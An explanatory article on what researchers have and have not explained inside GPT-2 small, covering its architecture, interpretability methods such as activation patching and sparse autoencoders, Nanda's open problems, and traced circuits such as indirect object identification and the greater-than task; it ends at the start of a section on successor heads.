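# What Is Still Unexplained in GPT-2 Small

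## GPT-2 small and the tools used to study it

GPT-2 small is a language model with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the smallest of four models that OpenAI described in February 2019. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token, or piece of text, that could come next. It is weak by present standards but is now important in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs. Researchers can describe in detail certain attention heads, some of what the early layers do, and a few short behaviours from end to end. Much of the rest has no accepted explanation.

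Researchers study GPT-2 small partly because of how OpenAI released it. OpenAI at first withheld the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, because of concerns about misuse, and gave the public only the small one, "for researchers to experiment with" (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Anyone can still download the same weights, and Hugging Face's *GPT-2* page lists about ten million downloads in one month. The model also runs on modest hardware, so a researcher can alter each component in turn and rerun the model each time. Researchers can also build on earlier results. In a well-known paper, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced a single grammatical task to a circuit of 26 attention heads, which later researchers used as a reference for judging automated methods (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, 2026). When McCormick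 (2025) began studying the model's heads, another group had already shared notes on all 144 of them.

### From a prompt to a prediction

TransformerLens is a software library that gives access to a model's internal activations. Its worked notebook, *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, uses a prompt that begins with "After John and Mary went to the store" and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". English readers expect "Mary" next.

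A tokenizer, a fixed program outside the network, first splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. OpenAI built the vocabulary by starting from single bytes and merging sequences that often occur together, so common words are usually one token and rarer ones are split into several. "Hello world" becomes tokens 15496 and 995. *Transformer Architecture* gives the example of "Barack Obama", which takes three tokens. The tokenizer attaches a space to the word after it, so " Mary" and "Mary" are different tokens. The milk prompt is 16 tokens long. The notebook adds an end-of-text marker in front because the model handles the first position oddly, and the marker tends to make its behaviour more stable.

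Each token number picks out a row of 768 numbers from a table of token embeddings, and each position picks out a row from a second table, which has 1,024 rows and so sets the longest input. The sum of the two rows starts the residual stream at that position. Twelve layers, numbered 0 to 11, then add to the stream in turn. Each layer has an attention block followed by an MLP block:

x ← x + Attention(LN(x))

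x ← x + MLP(LN(x))

LN stands for LayerNorm, which shifts and rescales the 768 numbers to mean zero and variance one, then applies a learned scale and offset to each. Blocks change the stream only by adding to it, so the final stream is exactly the sum of the two embeddings and the outputs of the 24 blocks. Several of the tools below rely on this. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel in which what one layer writes stays there for every later layer to read, unless some component writes its negative.

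Only attention moves information from one position to another. Each attention block has 12 heads that work in parallel. If xᵢ is the normalised stream at position i, a head computes three vectors of 64 numbers from it, a query, a key and a value:

qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ + b_Q,  kᵢ = W_K xᵢ + b_K,  vᵢ = W_V xᵢ + b_V

The match between the query at position i and the key at position j fixes how much weight the head puts on j:

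Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / 8) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / 8)

The sum runs over the positions from the first up to i, since the model has no access to later tokens, and 8 is the square root of 64. The head then averages the values with these weights and maps the result back to 768 numbers:

output at i = W_O Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The block sums the outputs of its 12 heads and adds one shared bias. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that each head's calculation separates into two parts. W_Q and W_K determine where the head takes information from, while W_V and W_O determine what it takes and what it writes. For example, on sentences like the milk prompt, head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9, both counted from 0) attends largely from the final " to" to " Mary", and its output at " to" raises the score of " Mary". By layer 9, the stream at a position may hold information that earlier heads moved there from other positions, so a high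 attention weight shows which position the head drew on, but not whether the token there mattered.

The MLP block treats every position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a curve called GELU to each, and maps them back:

MLP(x) = W_out GELU(W_in x + b_in) + b_out, where GELU(z) = z·Φ(z)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU turns an input of 2 into 1.95 and an input of −2 into −0.05, so it is close to the simpler ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The released code approximates GELU with a tanh formula. The exact shape hardly matters. *A simpler GELU activation function approximation* (2025) gives a cruder formula, 0.5z(1 + tanh 0.8z), whose error is hard to see on a plot. Each of the 3,072 hidden units is an MLP neuron. One row of W_in determines when the neuron is active, and one column of W_out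 determines what it adds to the stream.

A final LayerNorm follows layer 11. The model then reuses the token-embedding table, multiplying the stream by it to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities. For the milk prompt, " Mary" has the highest logit, 18.09, and a probability of 70%. " the" (15.38) and " John" (15.35) come next, each with a probability a little under 5%. Logits are easiest to read as differences. The gap of 2.74 between the two names makes " Mary" e^2.74, or about 15, times as likely as " John".

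### Where the parameters are

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) says the small model has 117 million parameters, a counting error that OpenAI later acknowledged. Readers can calculate the correct number from the dimensions above.

| Part | Calculation | Parameters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 | 31.0% |
| Position embeddings | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 | 0.6% |
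| Attention | 12 × (4 × 768² + 4 × 768) | 28,348,416 | 22.8% |
| MLP blocks | 12 × (2 × 768 × 3,072 + 3,072 + 768) | 56,669,184 | 45.5% |
| LayerNorms | 25 × 2 × 768 | 38,400 | 0.03% |

The total is 124,439,808 parameters, which matches the figure in *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*. The MLP blocks hold twice as many parameters as attention, and researchers understand them least. Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their 2021 analysis, saying they had had much less success with them than with attention. One difficulty is that all 36,864 MLP neurons write into the same 768-dimensional residual stream, which works out to 48 neurons per dimension.

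Parameter counts are only a rough guide to how much there is to explain. The token embeddings make up almost a third of the model, but as input they are a lookup table from which each token uses a single row. An MLP block, by contrast, uses all its weights to process every token.

### Loss and perplexity

OpenAI trained the model to lower its loss. The loss at each point in a text is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If the milk sentence goes on with " Mary", the loss at that point is −ln 0.70, or 0.36 nats. If it goes on with " the", the loss is 3.06 nats. The model's overall loss is the average over a large number of tokens.

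GPT-2 small has a loss of about 3.12 on OpenWebText, a public imitation of its training set, WebText. A model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary of 50,257 tokens would have a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.82. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so GPT-2 small's perplexity is e^3.12, or about 23, the same as for an even choice among 23 tokens. WebText held some 8 million documents from pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had upvoted, excluding Wikipedia. OpenAI released only a sample of it.

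The perplexities in the original paper are not directly comparable with per-token perplexities. Radford and colleagues reported 37.50 for the small model on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, but they averaged the loss over the dataset's own units, usually words, and a word is often more than one token.

### Reading a component's direct effect

Direct logit attribution measures each component's direct contribution to a logit, which is possible because the final stream is a sum of the components' outputs. The researcher takes the vector that the component added at the last position, scales it the same way the final LayerNorm scaled the whole stream, and takes its dot product with the embedding of " Mary" minus the embedding of " John". The result is the component's share of the logit difference, and it is exact if the LayerNorm scale is treated as a constant.

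The TransformerLens notebook applies it to eight prompts of the same kind, made from four sentences with each name in turn as the right answer. The logit difference averages 3.55, so the right name is about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. Almost all of the increase in logit difference comes from attention in layer 9, chiefly Heads 9.6 and 9.9. The MLP blocks contribute little directly. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower the logit difference, and Head 10.7 alone cuts the ratio between the two names by a factor of about seven. The method measures only direct contributions to the output, so a head in layer 3 that affected the answer only through Head 9.9 would score near zero.

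### Ablation and activation patching

Detecting indirect effects requires intervening on the model and running it again. The simplest method is ablation. Researchers replace the output of Head 9.9 with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and measure how far the logit difference falls. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. With either replacement, the fall can understate the head's normal contribution. When researchers ablate one of the heads that copy the name in GPT-2 small, backup heads that usually contribute little partly compensate for it.

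Ablation also doesn't show what information a component carried. If ablating a component spoils the answer to "The Colosseum is in", the component may have carried information about the landmark, the language of the sentence, or the need for a place name. Activation patching narrows this down by using two prompts. In the example from *PatchLens* (2026), the researcher first runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", which yields "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with the corresponding one from the first run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. Information the two prompts share, such as the language, can't explain the shift because the replacement leaves it unchanged.

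In the notebook, the second prompt swaps the name of the giver, which reverses the right answer and changes the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.55. Copying the original residual stream into the swapped run, one layer and one position at a time, shows where the information that determines the answer is. In the early layers, copying restores the original answer only at the second mention of a name. Around layers 7 and 8, the position where copying works shifts to the final " to". Finding which heads move this information requires patching single heads or the path between two heads.

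Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of copying matters. If either of two heads can do a job alone, spoiling one of them in a good run changes nothing, because the other still works, but repairing either one in a spoiled run restores the answer. If the job needs both heads, spoiling one is enough to break the answer, and repairing only one doesn't restore it. An experimenter who patches in only one direction can therefore miss part of a circuit.

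Another problem with patching one site at a time is that a head's effect might be different once a head upstream has changed. If patching a head changes the logit difference by 0.5, researchers drawing a circuit diagram tend to treat that 0.5 as a fixed property of the head. Kadu and colleagues proved for simplified connections that single-site experiments can miss such interactions, then tested one directly in GPT-2 small. They changed an upstream head in the name circuit while fixing the output of the head that copies the name. In the median run, the copying head's effect moved by only 2.62% of its typical size. The result is reassuring for this connection, but they call it exploratory, and it covers only one link in one circuit.

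### Learned features

All of these tools require a list of the model's parts, and the architecture provides one consisting of blocks, heads and neurons. Neurons may be poor units to study, though, because many are polysemantic, meaning that they activate on several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting the features overlap.

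A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a second, separately trained network that takes an activation vector x and rewrites it:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The vector f has many more entries than x, often tens of thousands, and each entry is one feature. Training makes x̂ match x while keeping nearly all entries of f at zero, so that each activation becomes a sum of a few feature directions. As an invented example, the stream at the second " John" in the milk prompt might break down into one feature for male first names, one for names that have already occurred and one for the start of a clause.

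An SAE describes what an activation contains at one point in the model, but it doesn't show how the model computed it. Transcoders are used to study that computation, usually in an MLP block. A transcoder receives the block's input and learns to reproduce the block's output using a few active features. Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and one neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". In a real block, that work might be spread over dozens of neurons that each have other roles too. A good transcoder would represent it with one feature that activates on "Nobel" plus "Peace" and raises the logit for "Prize".

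Both kinds of network are approximations, and researchers often grade them by loss recovered. Suppose that the intact model has a loss of 3.12, that zeroing one block raises it to 5.12, and that using a transcoder in place of the block gives a loss of 3.32. The transcoder removes 1.8 of the 2.0 nats that zeroing added, so it recovers 90% of the loss. But the remaining 0.2 nats still raise the whole model's perplexity from about 23 to about 28, even though only one of its 24 blocks has been replaced.

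## What it takes for a component to count as explained

Researchers say that a component is "explained" on the strength of very different results. One may have a list of texts that activate it, another an ablation that spoils a behaviour, and a few have worked through the weights. The field has no agreed standard. Neel Nanda, who wrote TransformerLens and leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, published a long list of open problems in 2022–23, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its instalment on methods, *200 COP in MI Techniques Tooling and Automation*, describes a field too young for an established toolkit, in which each paper uses somewhat ad hoc techniques. At least five claims go under the one word:

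- Trigger: what makes the component active.
- Output: what it adds to the residual stream.
- Importance: that some behaviour depends on it.
- Derivation: why it acts as it does, worked out from the weights.
- Replacement: that the explanation can stand in for the component on ordinary text without much loss.

A component can satisfy one of these and fail the others. Suppose, for example, that an MLP neuron in layer 6 is active on years, such as " 1995" and " 2012".

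### Five tests of one neuron

The usual evidence for a trigger is a list of the texts on which a neuron is most active. Nanda's website Neuroscope gives the top 20 for every neuron in several models. For the invented neuron, all 20 texts contain a year, and the neuron is also active on nearly all other years, so years do activate it.

A list of top examples can't show whether only years activate the neuron. Suppose that in a million tokens of web text its activation exceeds 0.5 on 4,000 tokens. A thousand of them are years, with an average activation of 3. The other 3,000 are page numbers, prices and closing brackets, with an average of 0.8. None of those 3,000 reaches the top 20, but they supply 44% of the total activation across the 4,000 tokens. In problem 6.34, Nanda asks researchers to look at examples from lower in the range for this reason. Problem 6.31 adds a comparison with random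 mixtures of neurons as a control. People are good at finding a theme in any 20 texts, so a theme is stronger evidence if random mixtures yield one less often.

Part of the neuron's output is simpler to read. Multiplying the neuron's column of W_out by the token embeddings gives its direct effect on the logit of every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that the year neuron mostly raises ")", " season" and " election", all of which often follow a year. Problem 6.32 proposes checking a neuron's outputs against its triggers, and here the two fit. But the neuron writes the same vector, only more weakly, when a price activates it, and " election" rarely follows a price. Five more layers also read the stream after layer 6, so the direct effect may not be the neuron's main one. *200 COP in MI Techniques Tooling and Automation* mentions two further ways to misread a component's direct effect, since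 the component may help by lowering the logits of wrong tokens or by changing the scale of the final LayerNorm.

To show that a component matters, a researcher has to choose a behaviour and intervene on the component. For example, after "(Smith, 1995" the next token should be ")" and not ",". If ablating a neuron cuts the logit difference between the two from 2.0 to 1.2, the neuron matters for closing citations. If the difference doesn't change, the neuron might still matter, because a backup component could be hiding its role. A drop isn't always informative either. Ablating the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small ruins nearly everything the model does, so a drop on citations after that ablation would show nothing specific about citations. Nanda trusts activation patching more when copying a single activation is enough to flip the answer.

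Derivation starts from the neuron's input, w_in · LN(x) + b. The stream x is a sum of earlier outputs, so with the LayerNorm scale held fixed, the input splits into one contribution from the embeddings and one from each earlier block. A researcher could compute the contribution of the embeddings and the first MLP layer for all 50,257 tokens and find that years score highest. That would explain the link between year tokens and the neuron without running any text, and it would cover years that no one had tried. It would still leave out whatever the heads and MLP blocks of layers 1 to 6 add. If a head in layer 4 raises the neuron's input when a year is inside brackets, the derivation is incomplete until someone derives that head's action too. Complete derivations therefore get harder in later layers, because each one depends on derivations for earlier components.

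The last test is to replace the neuron's real activation with the one the explanation predicts. For "active on years", the rule is to set the activation to 3 on a year and to 0 on any other token. Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.1200, holding the neuron at its average raises the loss to 3.1210, and the rule gives 3.1207. The rule removes only 30% of that increase, so it fails. It misses the 3,000 other tokens that activate the neuron, as well as the variation among years, where the real activation may range from 1 to 5 depending on context.

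The rule raises the loss by only 0.0007 nats, but almost any rule for one neuron out of 36,864 would look harmless by that absolute measure. If every neuron's rule raised the loss by the same amount and the increases simply added up (they wouldn't, quite), the total increase would be about 26 nats, far more than the entire 10.82-nat loss of a model that gives every token equal probability. "Without much loss" therefore has to mean a small share of the damage that ablation does.

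A replacement test can also work without a formula. Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, swaps activations that an explanation treats as equivalent. If the year neuron only detects whether a token is a year, its activation on " 1995" in a citation should be exchangeable with its activation on " 2012" in a football report. Swapping them should then barely change the loss, but for this neuron it would change the loss more than that. Nanda called causal scrubbing his favourite attempt at a general confirmatory method, though he was still waiting to see how well it worked in practice.

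Passing the replacement test is not sufficient either. A transcoder with thousands of features could reproduce an MLP block closely even if no one could say what half of its features do. Researchers would then still have to explain the transcoder. A replacement counts towards an explanation only when a person can state and check what it does.

### One task or all text

Each claim also needs to state which inputs it covers. Wang and colleagues traced their 26 heads on sentences like the milk prompt, which are rare in ordinary text, but the same heads operate on all other text too. Several of the 26 are induction heads, which in general continue sequences that have already occurred in the text. In the name sentences they help to register that a name is a repeat, so "detects a repeated name" is a fair description of them on that task but a poor one elsewhere.

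The tools limit how much of a component's behaviour an explanation covers. Activation patching misses whatever its two prompts share, so if both describe someone giving something, a head that recognises this will appear to do nothing. If 50 of the 1,000 years in the year neuron's sample appear in citations, the citation experiment does not test the other 950.

Narrow tests are still useful when a rule has been tested more widely. A rule could reproduce 95% of a neuron's effect on web text and still be wrong on every citation, because citations are too rare to affect the average much. Someone who wants to know how the model closes brackets needs the result on brackets. Even a test on "all text" uses some particular collection of text. Problem 6.37 is to find neurons that seem to have a single trigger on web text, or on Python code, but turn out to have several when researchers study both.

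### What Nanda asked about GPT-2 small

When Nanda wrote his list, he counted only about three well-understood circuits in real language models and wanted at least 20 before researchers focused on automation. He graded the problems from A, for those a beginner might finish in days, to D, for ambitious ideas that still needed a plan. Many of them concern GPT-2 small by name or follow from the name circuit. The table lists the claims needed to answer each question. It gives both Nanda's problem numbers and those in Jay Bailey's community tracker, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, many of which are slightly higher.

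| Nanda | Tracker | Question | Claims demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 2.1 | Which induction heads use position arithmetic, and how? | Trigger, derivation |
| 2.10 | 2.11 | How does an induction head in a full-sized model work? | Derivation |
| 2.18 | 2.19 | Do the earlier heads of the name circuit have backups? | Importance |
| 2.19 | 2.20 | Is there a general pattern to backup behaviour? | Importance, derivation |
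| 2.20 | 2.21 | How do duplicate-token heads find earlier copies? | Derivation |
| 2.22 | 2.23 | What do the name-copying heads, their backups and their opponents do on other text? | Trigger, output, importance |
| 2.23 | 2.24 | When do other heads compensate for an ablated one? | Importance, derivation |
| 2.25 | 2.26 | How does Head 4.11 attend to the previous token? | Derivation |
| 2.25 (number used twice) | 2.27 | What do MLP layers after the first add to the name task? | Output |
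| 2.27 | 2.29 | Why are there so many induction heads, and how do they specialise? | Trigger, output, importance |
| 2.28 | 2.30 | Why does ablating the first MLP layer ruin the model? | Output |
| 9.10 | 9.10 | Do a neuron's triggers match its effect on the logits? | Trigger, output |
| 9.44 | 9.45 | Does any neuron have a single trigger across its whole range? | Trigger |
| 9.50 | 9.51 | Do some neurons regularly suppress the correct next token? | Output, importance |

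Derivation comes up so often because different mechanisms can produce the same attention pattern. Take "Harry Potter met Harry". In the standard account of induction, an earlier head records at " Potter" that " Harry" came before it. At the second " Harry", the induction head searches for that record, attends to " Potter" and raises its logit. With position arithmetic, an earlier head finds the first " Harry" and copies its position to the second, and the induction head attends to the position one further on. The induction head attends to " Potter" in both cases, so a researcher can't tell from its attention pattern which mechanism is at work. Problem 6.23 is to find an automatic way to distinguish them.

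Question 2.20 is about how duplicate-token heads attend from a repeated token to its earlier copy. If queries and keys simply matched when the tokens were identical, every token would match itself best, whether or not it had occurred before, so something in the weights has to handle this. Nanda suggested studying the heads on random tokens with a few repeats, where grammar can't interfere.

The backup questions are about the importance test itself, since researchers need to know when ablation will understate a head's role. Nanda suggested that dropout might cause the backups. Dropout zeroes activations at random during training, so the model might have learned to keep spares. Problem 2.24 suggests comparing the model with GPT-Neo, a model of the same size trained without dropout.

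No one doubted that the first MLP layer (2.28) was important, but Nanda had no account of what it writes that all later components depend on.

None of the questions in the table requires replacing a component with its explanation. Problem 6.46 comes closest, as it calls for general, quantitative ways to show that an accepted circuit, such as the name circuit, is the true one, or to disprove it. Answering every question could therefore still leave open how well the explanations would work in place of the components on ordinary text.

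### Which questions attracted work

Bailey's tracker splits Nanda's list into 339 rows, with one column for completed work and another for work in progress. Its *Card View for COP* marks completed work on 13 rows. Four of the 13 are among the 38 problems about circuits in real models: continuing common sequences (Nanda's 2.2), factual recall (2.6), choosing pronouns (2.11), and checking for the name circuit in copies of GPT-2 small that a Stanford group trained from different random starts (2.17). The entry on sequences describes preliminary findings about Head 9.1, and its contributor called them "rushed and crude".

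None of the questions in the table above has any completed work. One person signed up to work on the general pattern of backup behaviour in July 2023. The 63 problems on neurons have no completed work and no volunteers. Three more of the 13 entries are for automatic detectors of previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads. These detectors find heads with a given attention pattern, which establishes their triggers but doesn't explain how the weights produce the pattern.

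However, the tracker understates what researchers did, because it depended on people reporting their own work and its latest dated entry is from April 2024. Its row for problem 2.22 is blank, although researchers have since published an account of Head 10.7, one of the heads in question, that covers 76.9% of the head's effect. A blank row shows that no one reported an answer, which is weak evidence that none exists.

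Researchers also turned to other work. When Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, drew up its own project list, Nanda's was more than a year and a half old, and Apollo judged many of its ideas to be behind the frontier. Nanda himself came to call the list out of date, partly because it didn't discuss sparse autoencoders. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he describes how his team later gave up ambitious reverse engineering to work on testable proxy tasks in current models. Researchers can succeed at such a task by improving a result on it, without establishing any of the five claims about a particular head.

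### Doubts about the parts themselves

All five claims take the component as given. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review that Nanda co-wrote and that shares the tracker's title, treats the choice of components as an open problem too. It presents reverse engineering as decomposing a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions, with unsolved problems at every step. The network may not compute in units of heads and neurons, and sparse autoencoder features leave out some of what the activations contain.

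Because of this doubt, the year neuron's failure could mean either that the description was bad or that the neuron was the wrong thing to describe. If the model spreads its information about years over 30 neurons, each of which also responds to other things, no short sentence about one of them would pass the replacement test, however carefully worded, but a description of the combined signal might. Two of Nanda's neuron problems also concern this. Problem 9.46 is to find a feature that several neurons represent together, and 9.47 is to find out what happens when researchers ablate only some of them.

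Sharkey and colleagues warn against treating a plausible hypothesis as a conclusion. The year label came from 20 texts a researcher had already seen, so those texts can't also confirm it. A fairer test would be to predict the neuron's activation from the label on new cases, such as "in 1066", "page 1995" and "$2012", before running the model on them.

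## The behaviours that have been traced, and how far the traces reach

Researchers have traced only a few of GPT-2 small's behaviours through its heads and layers. The best studied are continuing a repeated sequence, choosing between two names, and naming a year later than a given one. All are narrow tasks whose answers a program can score.

### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour, because their weights are much harder to analyse in large models with MLP blocks. At the second "Harry" in "Harry Potter met Harry", an induction head must attend to " Potter" (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

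This definition can be tested on text without grammar or meaning. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. In the second half, the correct prediction is always the token that followed the current one in the first half. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to that token and among the 20 that contributed most to the prediction.

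Researchers usually list five induction heads in the model: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.2 and 7.10. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn and ranked them by how much more this hurt performance on induction than on ordinary text. Head 5.5 came third, 6.9 came 15th and 7.2 came 27th, but 7.10 and 5.1 came 129th and 130th. A head can therefore have the attention pattern of an induction head even though removing it does no special harm to induction.

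### Choosing between two names

Wang and colleagues called their main task indirect object identification (IOI). In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the subject, John, gives something to the indirect object, Mary, so the next token should be " Mary". They generated such sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

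To find the heads responsible, they worked backwards from the logits with path patching, a form of activation patching that follows one route at a time. The researcher replaces what one head sends to another with what it would have sent on a sentence with three unrelated names. All other heads keep their original outputs, so any change in the answer must have come through that route. On the example sentence, the resulting account runs as follows:

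1. At " went", previous-token heads record that " John" came just before.
2. At the second " John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first " John". Induction heads attend to " went", which they find through the record from step 1. Both groups write a signal that the name is a repeat and where its first copy stands.
3. At the final " to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second " John" and copy the signal to the end of the sentence. There it changes the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to " John".
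4. The name movers attend mostly to " Mary" instead, and copying that name raises its logit.

| Class | Heads | Attention in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | From " went" to the first " John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | From the second " John" to the first |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | From the second " John" to " went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | From " to" to the second " John" |
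| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | From " to" to " Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | From " to" to " Mary", lowering its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Varies from head to head |

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. For all three name movers, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This supports the claim that the name movers copy names whatever the sentence.

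The S-inhibition heads could be passing on the name to avoid, its position, or both. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. A simple formula fits the results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t

Here p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name, and t is 1 if the signal carries the right name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the other name in the sentence. With the right name but the wrong position, the formula gives −1.32, and the measured value was −0.99. Position therefore matters more than the name. The position signal also seems to be relative, since putting more words in front of the sentence left the logit difference almost unchanged (3.56 before and 3.57 after). Wang and colleagues could not say exactly how the heads encode this position.

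The account led to a successful prediction. If the model avoids whichever name has occurred twice, repeating Mary should make it wrongly prefer John more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model preferred John from 0.7% to 23.4%. With another mention of John instead, the share was 0.4%. The circuit doesn't fully explain the errors, though, because the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second " Mary", which never happens in the original sentences.

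### Scoring the name circuit

Wang and colleagues scored their circuit in three ways. Here M is the whole model, C is the circuit and F is the average logit difference. To run C, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on sentences with three different names. They did the same for heads in the circuit at positions where those heads had no role.

Faithfulness measures how close the circuit's logit difference, F(C), is to the full model's, F(M). The two differed by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full logit difference. But a smaller version with 13 of the 26 heads came closer, within 0.1. This version left out the backup and negative name movers, among others, so a high faithfulness score doesn't show that a circuit has all its parts.

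Completeness addresses this by removing the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the model. The gap |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should stay small for every K inside the circuit. Suppose a model has two separate groups of heads that can each find the right name, and a researcher discovers only one. The circuit looks perfectly faithful, but removing that group disables the circuit while the model still works. For the name circuit, the gaps were small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads. When they searched for the sets that widened the gap most, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what was missing from the circuit.

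Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter in at least one test. Each head passed once the experimenters had removed suitable other heads. With the other three S-inhibition heads gone, removing Head 8.10 cut the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Removing Head 9.0 in the equivalent test cut it only from 0.45 to 0.41.

The name movers look unimportant in some tests. Ablating all three lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Khadka ranked 144 single-head ablations for this task, and Head 9.6, one of the name movers, came 138th. Ranking heads this way favours bottlenecks such as the S-inhibition heads and underrates heads that have substitutes.

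All these scores were also measured with every MLP block running. Removing any one block after the first made little difference, but removing all eleven of these later blocks together changed the logit difference from 3.56 to −1.1, so the wrong name had the higher logit. The 26 heads therefore depend on MLP computation that the circuit doesn't describe.

### Naming a later year

MLP blocks do the main work in the second well-known circuit. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The tokenizer splits 1732 into " 17" and "32", so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. They scored the model by the probability it gave to later years minus the probability it gave to the rest:

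Σ p(y) for y > 32, minus Σ p(y) for y ≤ 32

Over 10,000 prompts with different start years, the average was 0.817, where 1 would be perfect.

Their circuit has seven heads (5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8, 8.11 and 9.1) and MLP layers 8 to 11. At the final " 17", the heads attend to "32" and raise its logit. An induction head would do the same, since "32" followed the earlier " 17", and four of the seven are usually listed as induction heads. On their own, the heads would favour repeating the start year. MLP layers 9 and 10 raise the logits of all later years, while layer 11 raises those of roughly the next 50. Layer 8 affects the output mainly through the layers above it.

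To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues changed the start year to 01 everywhere except along the circuit's paths. The score was 0.727, about 89% of the original. When they instead changed the year only along the circuit's paths, the score fell to −0.366.

They then looked at the neurons in layer 10 and could ablate most of them with almost no effect. Because a neuron always writes the same vector, at varying strength, no single neuron can favour years above 32 in one prompt and years above 70 in another. Summing the outputs of the ten most important neurons gives a rough version of the right pattern, and adding more neurons sharpens it.

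It's less clear how the neurons distinguish later years from earlier ones. The start years lie in order along a curve in the activations, which could help the model compare them. But removing the two dimensions that contain the curve barely changed the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues left open whether the MLP layers compare numbers or look up memorised answers.

### The same task with learned features

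*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, returns to this task with a different tool, a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the output of every later MLP block as well as their own. The transcoder had 589,824 features across the 12 layers and a token accuracy of 59%, so it is a rough substitute for the real blocks.

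In both accounts, information travels from the last digits of the start year to the final position, and components in later layers make large years more likely and small ones less likely. Goodfire reached this result without the long series of patching experiments that Hanna and colleagues needed.

They differ on how the comparison works. One of the most influential features, in layer 8, strongly raises years above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it can favour 62 even when the start year is 90. Another is active only for start years from 6 to 14 and raises years between 10 and 30. A third raises even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it is active before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons".

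The narrow features look more like entries in a lookup table than the neurons do. However, Goodfire chose its features by their influence on one prompt, with the start year 1711, which favours features specific to numbers near 11. Choosing them by their influence across many start years might give results closer to the original analysis, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model memorises or calculates.

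Hanna and colleagues also tested their circuit on other prompts. It recovered 98.8% of performance on "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", where YY stands for the start year, and 88.9% on a similar sentence about prices. On a list of rising years, it recovered only 67.8% until they added MLP layer 7 and two more heads. For "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the answer should be an earlier year, but the model used the same circuit and predicted later ones. On "17YY is smaller than 17", it used other components and always repeated YY. The circuit therefore applies to a family of similar sentences, including some where it gives the wrong answer, but not to "greater than" comparisons in general.

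### Successor heads and negation

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads in several model families, including GPT-2, that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "3" into "4". They identified these heads from the weights by passing each token's embedding through the first MLP layer and one head's value and output matrices, then converting the result to logits. They counted a head as a successor head if it ranked the next item above every other member of the token's sequence for more than half the tokens tested.

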